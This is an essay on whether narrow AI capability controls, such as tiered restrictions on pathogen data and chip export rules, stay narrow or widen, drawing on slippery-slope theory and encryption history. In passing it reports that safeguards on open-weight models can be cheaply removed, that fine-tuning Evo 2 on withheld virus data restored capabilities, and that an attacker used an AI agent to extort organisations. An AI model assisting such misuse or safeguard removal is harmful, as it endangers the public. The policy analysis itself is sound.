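# Whether targeted AI capability controls are a stable compromise or a way station

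## What targeted controls are and why two camps object

A targeted AI capability control is a restriction limited to a named hazardous capability, or to the models, data, users or acts tied to it. The capabilities are mostly designing pathogens and breaking into computers. Such controls appeal to people who would leave AI in general open and meet its dangers by strengthening society's defences, but who would rather not make a few abilities available to everyone. People disagree about whether this position can last or will lead to some other policy.

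*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such control. It sorts biological data into five tiers by how much each type would help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest tier holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest tier holds data from which a model could learn what makes a variant of a pandemic virus spread faster, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than the known natural strains. Researchers would need approval to use the most sensitive data. They would then send their code to a secure computing environment that holds the data, and only checked results would leave it.

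Two camps object to proposals like this one. Advocates of openness expect the restriction to spread from virus data to biological models and then to AI models of every kind. Advocates of nonproliferation, who want to limit who can obtain dangerous AI, think the proposal targets the wrong thing. They are concerned about models like ChatGPT and Claude, but Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, an author of the framework, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of those two.

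### Models, weights and open release

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit a set of examples. The larger version of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it or train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

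Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Developers therefore lose control once they publish, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Users can also often cheaply remove safeguards added after the main training, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

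Evo 2 is also a specialised model, built for a single field. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose. They learned from text on almost every subject, so the same model can draft a contract, repair software and explain how a virus enters a cell. Specialised biological models are smaller, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. Their developers typically publish the weights, according to the AI Security Institute.

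The developers of Evo 2 imposed a targeted control on themselves. According to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, they left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. As intended, the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of the researchers behind the five-tier proposal then fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing kind of virus. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model was better than the original at predicting human-virus sequences outside its training data and which coronavirus variants escape immunity. That result explains much of the appeal of controlling data, because the model's weights are already public and the missing data is the only thing anyone can still withhold.

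### Resilience and nonproliferation

Resilience means reducing harm by strengthening defences and recovery across society, whoever holds the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting resilience first. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its dangers call for much the same kinds of policy as those of earlier technologies. They do not consider AI minor, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

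Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, at the points an attacker has to get past: email filters, safer browsers, and staff who can recognise a fraudulent message. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so a model strict enough to refuse the fraudster would refuse the marketer too. For bioweapons, they would screen purchases of materials. There are several places to do this because, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out, somebody has to turn a digital design into physical DNA, assemble it correctly and test it in a laboratory before it threatens anyone.

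Narayanan and Kapoor also propose a wider programme. Much of it should help however AI develops, including support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They would pursue open model releases and wide access to AI for defenders more cautiously, and stay ready to change course. Those measures add resilience if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appears.

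Nonproliferation means reducing harm by limiting who can obtain a dangerous technology. For AI, the usual instruments are export controls on hardware, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights. The case for these controls starts with how hard it is to undo a release. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures ranging from protecting weights against theft to stopping the training of powerful models.

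Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any government could enforce this. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training one, so enforcement would require ever harsher measures. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that weights are files anyone can copy, which makes them more like encryption software than uranium centrifuges.

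They also call nonproliferation brittle. When safety depends on a few companies keeping something to themselves, the defence fails if weights leak or a rival trains an equivalent model, and the policy will have drawn attention away from building other defences. Concentration adds another weakness. If much software relies on the same model, a single flaw exposes all of it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s.

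The pace of change supports the same conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting them, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. Electric motors did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still in hospitals and other places where errors are dangerous. If AI capabilities take this long to have large effects, institutions have time to adapt and governments have less reason to act on the models themselves.

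A thief can use a new tool without the testing, staff retraining and regulatory approval that a hospital needs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point in a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that an attacker can do harm without slow organisational adoption. They explain that their argument about misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. They had already separated their economic and safety arguments in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, so that a reader could coherently accept one and reject the other.

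The delay can be short. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026), drawing on a report by Anthropic, describes one person who robbed 17 organisations in about three months in 2025 using Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out long series of actions on a computer. Some ransom demands exceeded half a million dollars, and Anthropic disrupted the campaign only after it had done significant harm. The case counts against relying on slow adoption for protection. It doesn't refute resilience, because the attacker also needed a compromised login to a private network, and ordinary security can close that kind of gap.

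Events in 2026 had the same effect. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, and named cyberoffence as an urgent risk. In October, a run of critical software vulnerabilities became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, although he also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working.

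### Why a resilience advocate might accept a few restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that, "with limited exceptions", nonproliferation measures make society less resilient.

Restricting access to a model can directly support resilience by giving defenders time to prepare, provided they use it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the public and gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less careful developers had equivalent models. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but they do not expect the benefit to last while open-weight models trail the best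 closed ones by only months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) similarly allow for slowing the pace of change, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

Wrongly restricting virus data is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because a government can later lift a restriction but nobody can recall data once it has been posted online. This matters most when recovering afterward is a poor remedy, as in a pandemic. Pannu told Axios that such worst cases are worth trying to prevent even without knowing when they might happen.

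A narrow restriction may allow more openness elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if researchers keep control of the data needed to fine-tune a biological model for harm, developers can publish the model with less risk. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing does the most good then. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar middle position on open-weight models generally, supporting openness where people can manage the risks, along with investment in public readiness. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk*, opposes blanket or permanent limits on access because they could centralise power and weaken resilience. It favours giving defenders access first.

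Some restrictions leave models and data alone and limit only what people do with them. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade in saying that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Such a rule would still let anyone own the model.

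### What would make a boundary stable

Every targeted control has a boundary, the rule that sets what it covers. One camp wants the control to cover more and the other wants less.

Advocates of openness fear scope creep, in which a control is extended beyond the items or purposes officials adopted it for. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect demands for controls to escalate as capabilities advance unless proponents say where they would stop. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also raises the worry that governments can use access restrictions as political leverage over companies.

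Advocates of nonproliferation answer that the danger comes from general-purpose models, which gain hacking or virology skills along with their other abilities, and that controls exempting these models therefore fail to address the main threat. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects that without intervention, open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same risks as today's most advanced models.

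A targeted control is stable if its boundary stays in place through incidents and the arrival of new models. Otherwise, it is a way station to another arrangement. That may be a wider control, or no control at all if the technology makes the rule pointless or officials drop it. US policy moved in both directions in 2026. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the public release of an OpenAI model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

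Stability in this sense allows for some change. Officials can add a newly discovered virus to a list without moving the boundary if the rule already covers viruses of that kind, but adding chatbots would move it.

The best candidates for stability are principled boundaries, which follow from the reason for the control, so that the same reason says where it stops. A good reason is not sufficient, though, since a rule can have one and still be impossible to enforce or soon out of date. A boundary that is to withstand both camps has to pass four tests:

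1. It follows from its reason. The case for restricting data on how pandemic viruses spread gives no ground for restricting data on wheat genomes.
2. Outsiders can check it. A data archive can log who downloads a listed dataset, whereas no inspector can see which of the users mean harm.
3. It resists widening after an incident. Officials under pressure could stretch a rule about "dangerous models" to cover almost anything, but would need a new rule to go beyond a list of virus datasets.
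4. It still covers the hazard as technology moves. A rule for models above a fixed amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, fails once developers can get the same ability with less.

These tests can conflict, as the virus-data proposal shows. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear, narrow definitions, which are easier to check and harder to stretch. But they base their tiers on the assumption that dangerous abilities depend on particular kinds of data, above all laboratory measurements of how viruses behave. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and write that the framework will need revision if models can generalise that well from sequences. A boundary that nobody could revise would then protect very little, but advocates of openness fear the power to revise it.

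## The argument that narrow controls will widen

An advocate of openness can think a restriction on virus data harmless in itself and still oppose it because of what other people might do next. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A narrow control leaves some of the hazard in place.
2. Each incident then creates demand for more control.
3. The first control makes the next one cheaper to adopt.
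4. The backers of the first control have named no point at which they would stop.
5. Therefore controls will eventually cover general-purpose models and open-weight models.

This argument is a political forecast, so a legislature could decline to act even if all four premises were true. Its strength depends on how likely each step is and on what would happen without the first control.

### The reply to Derek Thompson

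Kapoor and Narayanan made their version of the argument in response to Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He contrasted it with the view that AI that can write its own code will build better AI, which will build still better AI, until the resulting abilities strain economies, laws and governments.

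In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson agrees with them about AI's slow effect on jobs. He disagrees with them about its danger, because AI models develop abilities that their developers did not foresee. He wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal and stop companies selling products "on the grounds that they're too dangerous". Kapoor and Narayanan infer that he favours such a plan, since he concludes that AI is abnormal. They concede that he left the details vague and that the account of what enforcement would involve is their own.

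They call such measures extraordinary interventions, which have three typical features. They are precautionary, restricting people because of harms that officials anticipate but nobody has yet demonstrated. They burden people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And they bypass the normal process of government, for example by emergency declaration or executive order. These features are matters of degree, and an intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. The virus-data proposal has the first two, but would lack the third if a legislature adopted it.

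Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls to widen when a government tries to keep a dangerous AI ability away from attackers permanently. AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that a bomb needs, so the government would have to restrict both open-weight models and public access to capable closed ones. That would require a licensing system with continuing authority over which models developers may release, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the system could soon extend to what researchers may publish. They do not expect every restriction to grow, and they rate voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention and chip export controls as a modest one.

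They also doubt that the process would end with AI. New digital technologies with dangerous uses will keep appearing, and each could prompt the same response, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the controls on nuclear weapons every few years.

So they ask proponents to say which controls they would accept and which they would reject. Would proponents restrict open-weight models, require approval for each new release, or limit the international movement of researchers who build the most advanced models?

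### How one restriction can lead to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision you oppose. He describes several ways this can happen, most of which do not require anyone to confuse the two decisions. In his view, the usual reply to slippery-slope arguments, that people can tell virus data from chatbots and can stop between the two, misses the point, because your seeing the line does not guarantee that other people will stop there.

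A first step can lower the cost of the next one. Volokh imagines a town considering street cameras. Twenty per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it. But 30 per cent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while one for plain cameras would get 56 per cent and pass. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

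An AI licence could work the same way. Suppose a government required one for models that design pathogens. It would hire evaluators, write tests and keep a register of developers. Extending the licence to chatbots might then take little more than a new definition. A secure computing environment for virus datasets would be far less useful for policing chatbots, so the risk of widening depends on what the government builds for the first control. Volokh notes that a town could deliberately buy cameras that do not work with face recognition.

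Narrow controls can also widen in two related ways without anyone changing their mind. Some people dislike a law but dislike seeing it flouted even more, so they support stricter enforcement once it exists. This comes closest to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. If people evade a rule on pathogen models by fine-tuning open-weight models, voters who never wanted the rule may still want the gap closed. Other people would accept either no restriction or a general one, but find an unequal one unfair. The developer of a specialised biological model might reasonably ask why a chatbot with the same ability is exempt.

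**Changed attitudes.** People with little time to study a question often take the law as evidence of what is right. Volokh expects this to happen more in fields that seem to need experts, as AI does. People may also remember a simpler reason for a law than the one officials gave. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let police record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dials, partly because callers know that telephone companies keep such records. When Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, both sides relied on that decision, but this part of the reasoning had dropped out of the debate. People could similarly remember a rule about laboratory measurements of pandemic viruses as the principle that governments may withhold dangerous training data, which would also cover textbooks on computer security.

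Narrow controls could widen through a series of small amendments. Voters and journalists pay little attention to such changes, and anyone who fights one risks looking like an extremist. Officials might add a family of viruses to a control list, then cover smaller biological models, then include chatbots fine-tuned on virology papers. A proposal to go straight to the last step would attract much more opposition.

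**Shifts in political power.** A restriction can shrink the group that would resist the next one. Volokh supposes that half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban fails with 47.5 per cent of the vote. If costly safety classes reduce owners to 40 per cent of voters, it passes with 53 per cent, even though opinion within each group is unchanged. Licensing costs might similarly drive out small developers of open-weight models and leave the field to companies that sell closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that those companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that entrench the largest firms.

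**Momentum.** Legislators do not know exactly how strong a movement is, so they judge partly by whether it has been winning. If a virus-data law passed over industry objections, some legislators would conclude that AI safety groups are stronger than they had thought and hesitate to oppose the next bill.

In any given case, some of these mechanisms are more likely than others. Of the six routes from gun registration to confiscation that Volokh lists, he finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier, practically in one and legally in the other. His vote shares are invented, and he says the subject badly needs empirical research. His article supports the claim that a narrow AI control could widen in these ways, but he doesn't estimate how often such controls do.

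### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a government restricts virus data and could then extend the controls in three steps, first to specialised biological models, then to closed general-purpose models, and finally to open-weight general-purpose models. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If each step makes the next more likely, so that the chances are 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 31.5 per cent.

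| How far the control extends | 50% at each step | 50%, then 70%, then 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No further than virus data | 50% | 50% |
| To specialised biological models | 25% | 15% |
| To closed general-purpose models as well | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| To open-weight general-purpose models as well | 12.5% | 31.5% |

The mechanisms Volokh describes can therefore matter a great deal even if they do not affect the first extension. In this example, they make the widest control about two and a half times as likely. They also make the first extension the best place to resist, because once it has happened, the chance of reaching the widest control is 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when the steps do not affect one another.

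Even in the second case, about two times in three the control does not extend to open-weight general-purpose models. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a 2003 article in the UCLA Law Review, makes the general point that one step on a slippery slope makes the next more likely without making it highly likely.

The percentages are made up, so they are no evidence about AI policy. They also omit how likely the widest control would be without the first one, which is the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to support the first. If that chance is 10 per cent, the restriction on virus data raises it by 21.5 percentage points. If it is 40 per cent, because a government with no rule in place would overreact to a disaster, the restriction lowers it by 8.5 points.

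### Objections to the premises

Nearly every law leaves some of the hazard in place. Speed limits do not prevent all crashes, yet most countries have not banned cars. The argument fails if it relies on the remaining danger alone, because it would then imply that no limited rule stays limited. Volokh accepts this, noting that societies have to allow some searches and some limits on speech despite the risk of going further.

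Whether the danger that remains under a narrow control creates pressure for wider controls depends partly on what the control's backers promised. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says chip controls give American AI models a lead of about seven months, which it values as time to strengthen defences. A control meant to delay a danger has not failed when the delay ends. But if officials had presented a control as a way to stop anyone from designing pathogens, it would look like a failure as soon as a model it didn't cover could design them, and officials would be under pressure to cover that model too.

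There is good recent evidence that scares create demand for controls. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, Anthropic's Mythos model so alarmed Vice President Vance that he summoned the heads of AI companies to discuss the weaknesses of small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. The administration had promised to clear the way for AI, but it was soon considering formal oversight. The alarm was about harm the model might cause to such places, so demand for controls can rise before a disaster happens.

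But opponents mobilise as well. Two days after the June 2026 directive restricting two Anthropic models, the security group AI Village helped draft an open letter of protest, as it recounts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026). Officials lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), though the timing does not prove that the letter had any effect. In July, in response to talk of restricting open-weight models, 235 companies signed a letter defending them, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI eventually signed it, although it had been warning policymakers about powerful open weights.

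Resistance should grow as a control widens, which weakens the assumption that each extension makes the next more likely. A rule on virus data affects a small number of laboratories, whereas a rule on general-purpose models affects much of the software industry. If three successive extensions had chances of 50, 30 and 10 per cent, each assuming the previous one had passed, the control would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of reaching open-weight general-purpose models. This is less reassuring for biologists, since large technology companies have little reason to spend money defending a small laboratory's right to publish its model. Victories over a control can also build momentum for repeal. Volokh cites a history of Prohibition in which New York's repeal of its state law in 1923 encouraged opponents of the national ban, who had never beaten it before.

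Even if a first control makes the next one easier to adopt, refusing it also has risks. Volokh acknowledges that blocking a modest measure can make a severe one more likely if it enrages a public that wants something done. Kapoor and Narayanan have a similar worry, but their remedy is to invest in resilience. They warn that policymakers who neglect that work may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. The June directive illustrates the danger of improvising. It applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

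A narrow law prepared in advance might have given officials a better option, or it might have made no difference, because the government would still have had its emergency powers. Nobody can observe what the same officials would have done under a different law, so this objection supports having a narrow control ready but doesn't show that it would prevent a harsher one.

The claim that proponents have named no stopping point was stronger in the spring of 2026 than it is now. In a July statement for Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He would instead require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He would also keep powerful chips from China and act against companies that train models on their rivals' model outputs on an industrial scale. In Fortune (2026) he favours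 rules that "leave room for open-weights models". In the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, would halt the development of the most advanced AI but sees no need to ban open weights, because current ones are not capable enough to improve themselves.

Masnick (2026) replies in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company would still ban everything that makes such models good, and Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. These opponents have a point about how far the proposal reaches. It already covers general-purpose models, and if a government could block a model that failed its tests, developers of the most capable open-weight models would in effect need approval for each release. As cheaper models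 improve, more of them would also become "sufficiently capable" without any change to the rule. The LessWrong post's position has a similar weakness, since its reason for leaving open weights alone would no longer apply if they caught up.

A stated limit also binds only the person who states it, so Congress can go further than Amodei says Anthropic would. This is why Volokh thinks constitutional rights can make modest regulation easier to pass, since people who trust the courts to block the extreme measure have less reason to fight the mild one. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It proposes that any licensing of weights include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

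### Justified extension and scope creep

Officials sometimes widen a control because they have learned something, though advocates of openness tend to treat widening as proof of scope creep. An extension is justified when new evidence shows that the original reason for the control also applies to something it had left out. If the original reason does not support the change, the extension is scope creep.

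Under the virus-data proposal, adding measurements from an unlisted family of viruses would be a justified extension if tests showed that AI models could also learn from them how to make pandemic viruses more dangerous. Using the approval system to keep out researchers who had criticised the government would be scope creep, even if the list of datasets stayed the same.

General-purpose models are the hard case. If careful tests showed that a chatbot had the capabilities a biological model would gain from the restricted data, the reason for the original control would apply to the chatbot too. It would support limiting the chatbot's help with virology, but not its help with tax returns. Advocates of openness would have been right that the control would spread, but wrong to call it scope creep. Anyone who objects to any restriction on general-purpose models still has grounds to oppose the first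 step. For everyone else, the dispute becomes about what the models can do and whether a restriction would help.

Volokh warns that people may credit a policy with an improvement that had another cause, and that a policy's backers often influence how others judge it. If no attack followed a restriction on virus data, officials might conclude that the restriction had worked and should be widened, even if nobody had been planning an attack. He suggests that those who fear a broader measure should bargain for a sound method of evaluation while the first measure is still under debate, because they have the most leverage then.

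Amodei proposes gathering evidence before widening controls. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes a plan in which governments would first require transparency from developers, then use what they learn to write binding rules, such as mandatory testing. Announcing this sequence in advance makes a later extension easier to distinguish from scope creep, because people can check whether the promised evidence appeared. Transformer objects that the plan is dangerously slow for someone who expects powerful AI within a year or two. By contrast, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, tells the interviewer Robert Wiblin that adopting the wrong rules too early could lock society into a brittle order.

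Ball's fear suggests another way to check whether officials are following the evidence, which is to see if they ever use it to narrow a control. If new tests showed that a listed dataset gave models no dangerous ability, officials who kept it on the list would be acting on something other than the evidence.

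## How earlier targeted controls fared: encryption, AI chips and embryo research

Officials sometimes narrow a technology control, as the United States did when it gave up most of its limits on exporting encryption between 1992 and 2000. Its limits on exporting AI chips mostly grew after 2022, though it sometimes eased them. The British rule that ends research on a human embryo after 14 days has not changed since Parliament set it in 1990.

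### Encryption: a control that shrank

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in just under 13 days. The same computer could need almost 2,300 years for a 56-bit key. Key length was therefore a convenient number for officials to base a control on.

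At the start of the 1990s, US law classed encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The licensing rule was meant to stop foreigners from getting codes that American intelligence agencies could not break. People in the US could use any encryption they liked. In 1992, after talks with the software industry, the government began letting companies export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, subject to a quick review.

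In April 1993 the Clinton administration went further and announced the Clipper chip, a device the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, but the plan shifted the government's attention from foreigners' messages to calls between Americans. Few customers wanted one, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could bypass the feature that gave police access. The project had ended by 1996.

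The administration then used the export rules to pursue the same goal. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. It also offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build key recovery, a way for police to obtain keys, within two years. Most companies preferred to sell one version of a product everywhere, so a condition on exports would also have affected the products Americans used. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee went further and approved a bill that would have required police access to encryption sold inside the United States, but the bill never became law.

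Up to that point, events had gone much as today's advocates of openness would predict. The export control left strong encryption available at home, officials wanted to close that gap, and the existing licensing system gave them leverage over companies. But within three years the government had abandoned both key recovery and most of the export limits.

Faster computers were one cause. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser, using idle machines. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Officials had chosen the limits so that intelligence agencies could break the encryption in exported products, but now amateurs could break it too.

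American companies also had foreign competitors that sold products with strong encryption, and anyone could read about the methods in published research. Netscape had to offer a 128-bit browser to Americans and a weaker 40-bit one to everybody else, just as banks and shops were starting to do business online. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls.

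Export rules on encryption were hard to enforce because people could write the code down. The State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book of encryption programs but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later exported its source code in printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

Pressure from the courts also helped to loosen the encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain an export licence. In April 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained such speech. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear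 the case, but the government rewrote its rules first, and the case left no binding precedent from the appeals court.

The government retreated in two stages. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed longer keys for banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Programmers could publish open source code online if they notified the government, and since 2021 most have not needed to notify it. Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's list, but the rules now mostly involve paperwork. Police have continued to want access long after Clipper, and in 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone.

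Faster computers, foreign competitors, commercial demand and the courts all pushed against the control within a few years, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The control also did harm after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys companies had built for export in the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick a modern connection into using them. This supports the resilience camp's complaint that restricting a defensive technology can leave everyone less safe, though it applies less to virus data, which few people need for their own protection.

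### AI chips: a control that grew, with retreats

In autumn 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the policy that became known as "small yard, high fence". The United States would closely guard a narrow set of technologies with military uses and leave other trade with China alone. Sullivan also wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies. In *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (CNAS, 2024), Geoffrey Gertz argues that these goals conflict, because the United States could not transform the technological contest with China without upsetting the wider economic order.

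In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first big rule. It restricted chipmaking equipment and required a licence to sell China any AI chip that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, met both conditions. It performed 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

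Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it could sell the chip to China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS removed the condition about data exchange and added a limit on processing power relative to a chip's area, so that manufacturers could not get round the rule by selling larger numbers of smaller chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), since November 2023 BIS has also required exporters to have a licence to supply companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even when the company receiving the chips is somewhere else.

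Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Its processing score was only 2,368, but its fast memory made it good at inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests). Meanwhile, China was trying to make its own AI chips. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of the high-bandwidth memory that such chips need and of more types of chipmaking equipment, and added about 140 companies and organisations to its restricted list.

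In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, along with new controls on some model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

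The control on model weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them still outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

Most of the rule never took effect. Two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for complying with the bulk of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Chipmakers and allied governments had objected to the worldwide limits. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including the category for model weights, until November 2026. The government nevertheless remained interested in controlling models, as its June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models showed.

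The Trump administration also changed course several times on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20, which the 2023 rule had allowed, would now require a licence that officials would normally refuse. In July it reversed this, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 a BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review.

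The H200's processing score is about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. As conditions of the new policy, BIS required buyers to screen their customers and an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States. By late February 2026 the government had not yet approved any H200 exports, according to Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*.

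In autumn 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms those companies owned. That November, during a trade truce with China, it suspended the extension for a year (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). China had gained leverage by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that the United States needs for products including missile guidance systems.

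The most recent change concerns companies that rent chips instead of buying them. A Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 had increased concern about such rentals in Southeast Asia.

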